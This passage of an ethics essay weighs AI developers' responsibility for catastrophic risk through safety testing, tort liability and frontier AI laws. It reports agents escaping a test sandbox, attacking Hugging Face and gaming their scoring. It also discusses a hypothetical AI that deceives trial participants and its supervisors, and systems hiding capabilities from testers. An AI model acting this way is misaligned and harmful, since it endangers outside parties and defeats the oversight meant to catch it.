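Amodei objects to comparing AI development to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train the systems, test them and hold them back. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

He is right that developers can change the odds, but they are still gambling if they go ahead while some risk remains. Someone who removes four of a revolver's five bullets makes it much safer, but still should not point it at anyone. The careful civilization described earlier launched only when its leaders had good evidence that the danger was gone. To earn the same credit, a developer needs similar evidence before going ahead.

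Häggström doubts that the companies' safety tests can show that a system is safe. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations that a system will face, and a capable system might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testing also carries risk, since staff have to run the system before they know whether it is safe. Häggström compares OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Both reports described disaster as unlikely and recommended further work, but the nuclear test and the release of GPT-4 had gone ahead without that work.

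Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times as high, and governments would close a bridge that dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers have built thousands of bridges and can measure how often they fail, but being unable to measure a risk is a reason for more caution.

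Anthropic's promise to stop if safe AI proves "impossible" would be a better defence if the company said what evidence would convince it. If "impossible" means that nobody could ever build AI safely, almost no evidence would be enough. The leaders in the paired case could have made and kept the same promise without waiting for the safe version they knew about. A more useful promise would be to stop whenever the company lacked good evidence that its next model was safe.

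### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on their own, could break into computers. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

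Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He thinks it would be easy but mistaken to dismiss the incident for that reason. Agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could have caused a catastrophe, and he fears that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

According to Amodei, the harm in this near miss stayed small largely because the agents weren't capable of doing more. That is less reassuring than if a safeguard had stopped them, because this protection weakens as new models become more capable.

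To judge how much OpenAI is to blame, we would need to know what its staff had reason to expect, how well they had designed the isolated environment, and whether anyone ignored a warning. They would not deserve much blame if they had taken every sensible precaution, even if the damage had been enormous. But if they had been careless about agents that they knew could break into computers, the small damage would not excuse them.

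Amodei also writes that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This is close to the control principle. If two companies tested similar agents with similar care and only one company's agents escaped, the other company was luckier but no more careful. It also follows that every developer has been on notice since the summer. A company that ran the same kind of test in the same way in December would be more reckless than one that did so in June, because its leaders would know what could happen.

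OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). These pauses suggest that the companies took the incident as a warning rather than as proof that they could cope. They deserve some credit for that, though pausing doesn't make their earlier conduct any more careful. Six weeks may be too short or too long, depending on what Anthropic finds out, so it should start training when it has the evidence it was waiting for.

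### What developers said they owed

In his September essay Amodei wrote that building AI too fast was "reckless", and that the industry had to increase its systems' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building the next generation of AI. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits, and that the United States seek agreements with China.

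Altman said he agreed, and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were still in testing.

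Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself. Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50, when the only safe option is to stop.

On 30 November Amodei published more specific proposals. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic would begin with a wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless, and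 revised the speed in his comparison from 50 km/h to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days would add only twelve weeks.

Amodei has a fair reason to wait only 14 days while wanting the law to require 60, because a company that waits alone may fall behind less careful rivals, whereas a law would slow everyone. But this doesn't show that 14 days is safe. The announcement also didn't obviously hurt Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 8% that morning. Congressman Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

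By late 2026 the heads of at least two leading AI companies had said publicly that the industry was moving too fast, so they can't claim later that nobody at the time expected them to slow down. But treating only the developers who spoke openly as reckless would be perverse, because it would teach others to keep quiet. A developer who admits a danger and acts accordingly is less to blame than one who deliberately avoids asking about it.

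### No one left to sue

Companies usually have to pay when they injure people, which gives them a reason to be careful. But nobody can sue after human extinction, as the law professor Gabriel Weil observes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected cost is at most $1 billion.

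Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller harm that reveals it. His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and struggles to recruit volunteers. It tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes a hundred people ill, and ordinary damages would cover the harm they suffer, which is $100,000 each, or $10 million in all.

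But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done something far worse. Suppose the court finds that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses) of $20 million for each of the hundred victims, bringing the company's total payment to $2.01 billion.

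His calculation needs adjusting if the smaller harm might never happen. Suppose the same risk of catastrophe comes with only a one-in-ten chance of a case that reaches court. For the company to expect to pay $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion in that case. The less likely such a case is, the larger the award must be, and a large enough award would also bankrupt the company.

Damages that fully reflected a serious risk of extinction would be more than any company could pay. American regulators often value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, and a 0.2% chance of them would cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. If courts counted the risk this way, almost any incident would bankrupt the company responsible. That may be a reason to forbid such risks outright.

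American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI system could seldom prove. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be acceptable, and those Weil proposes are two hundred times as large. He knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts could make some of these changes, but that legislatures are more likely to. He would also hold developers liable without proof of carelessness, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and require them to buy insurance.

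One objection is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury would know more because it would have seen how the system failed. A more troubling objection is that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making large ones less likely, which would remove the warnings that small failures provide. Weil accepts this danger, and would allow these damages only to the extent that preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

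Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate the AI industry properly. Another proposal, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make AI companies jointly cover any damages that one of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying more, so each would have a reason to watch the others. Nobody could collect damages under either approach after extinction, but Weil's plan at least takes the money beforehand.

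Luck would still affect who pays. Two companies might run the same risk of catastrophe, but only one might have a case like the clinical trial. That company would pay $2.01 billion and the other nothing. This resembles the lottery that David Lewis described, except that the draw happens while there is still somebody to pay the penalty. It could work well as a way of making every company careful, but the size of the award would not measure how much more blame the unlucky company deserves.

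### Duties that apply whatever happens

A law can penalise a company for lacking safeguards whether or not anything goes wrong, so that the penalty doesn't depend on luck. Three laws now do this for the most advanced AI systems.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 |
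| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster reporting of incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Like a ban on drunk driving, these laws mainly prohibit risky conduct rather than compensate victims. A company that ignores its own safety plan breaks California law even if its system never hurts anyone. California also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company risks breaking the law if it reassures the public with claims its own scientists don't believe.

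These laws are still much weaker than a drunk-driving law in one respect, because no legislature has set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. California lets developers write much of their own plan, as if each driver could publish his own alcohol limit and be fined only for exceeding it. The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, whereas a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million.

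Amodei's proposals would go further by letting a government stop a company from using a model that failed its tests. Outlawing postericide, as discussed earlier, would go further still by making some gambles criminal. Neither looks close to becoming law in the United States. According to TVW, President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI and relies on a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release.

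### If it goes well

Suppose that by 2040 AI has cured most cancers and no catastrophe has happened. This would be only weak evidence that the worriers were wrong, though many people will say they were. Someone who in 2026 thought the risk equally likely to be 15% or close to zero should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 54%. She would learn far more by finding out why the systems were safe.

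Researchers might discover that advanced AI was never likely to turn against people, as LeCun argues. Companies that had believed the risk was serious would still have been willing to take it. Researchers might instead find that a particular precaution prevented a disaster. The developers who took that precaution would deserve credit if they had good reason to expect it to work, and more if they had waited to check.

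A safe outcome could help Amodei's defence if records from the 2020s showed that other companies had copied Anthropic's safeguards and that these had lowered the risk for everyone. That would support his claim that the company did more good than harm. But it would excuse him only if the evidence he had in 2026 already made the claim reasonable, because otherwise he would have been right only by luck.

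People cured by AI could be grateful for their cures without approving of how fast the companies had moved. Unlike Gauguin's paintings, the cures might well have come anyway, a year or two later. Some people would have died during that delay, and a fair judge would have to count those deaths. She would also have to count the risk to everyone else, as it appeared when the developers made their choice.

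A good outcome would not show that the critics had been foolish. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If humanity survives to 2040, people may remember him as an alarmist. They should judge whether he was one by what his employers knew when he left.
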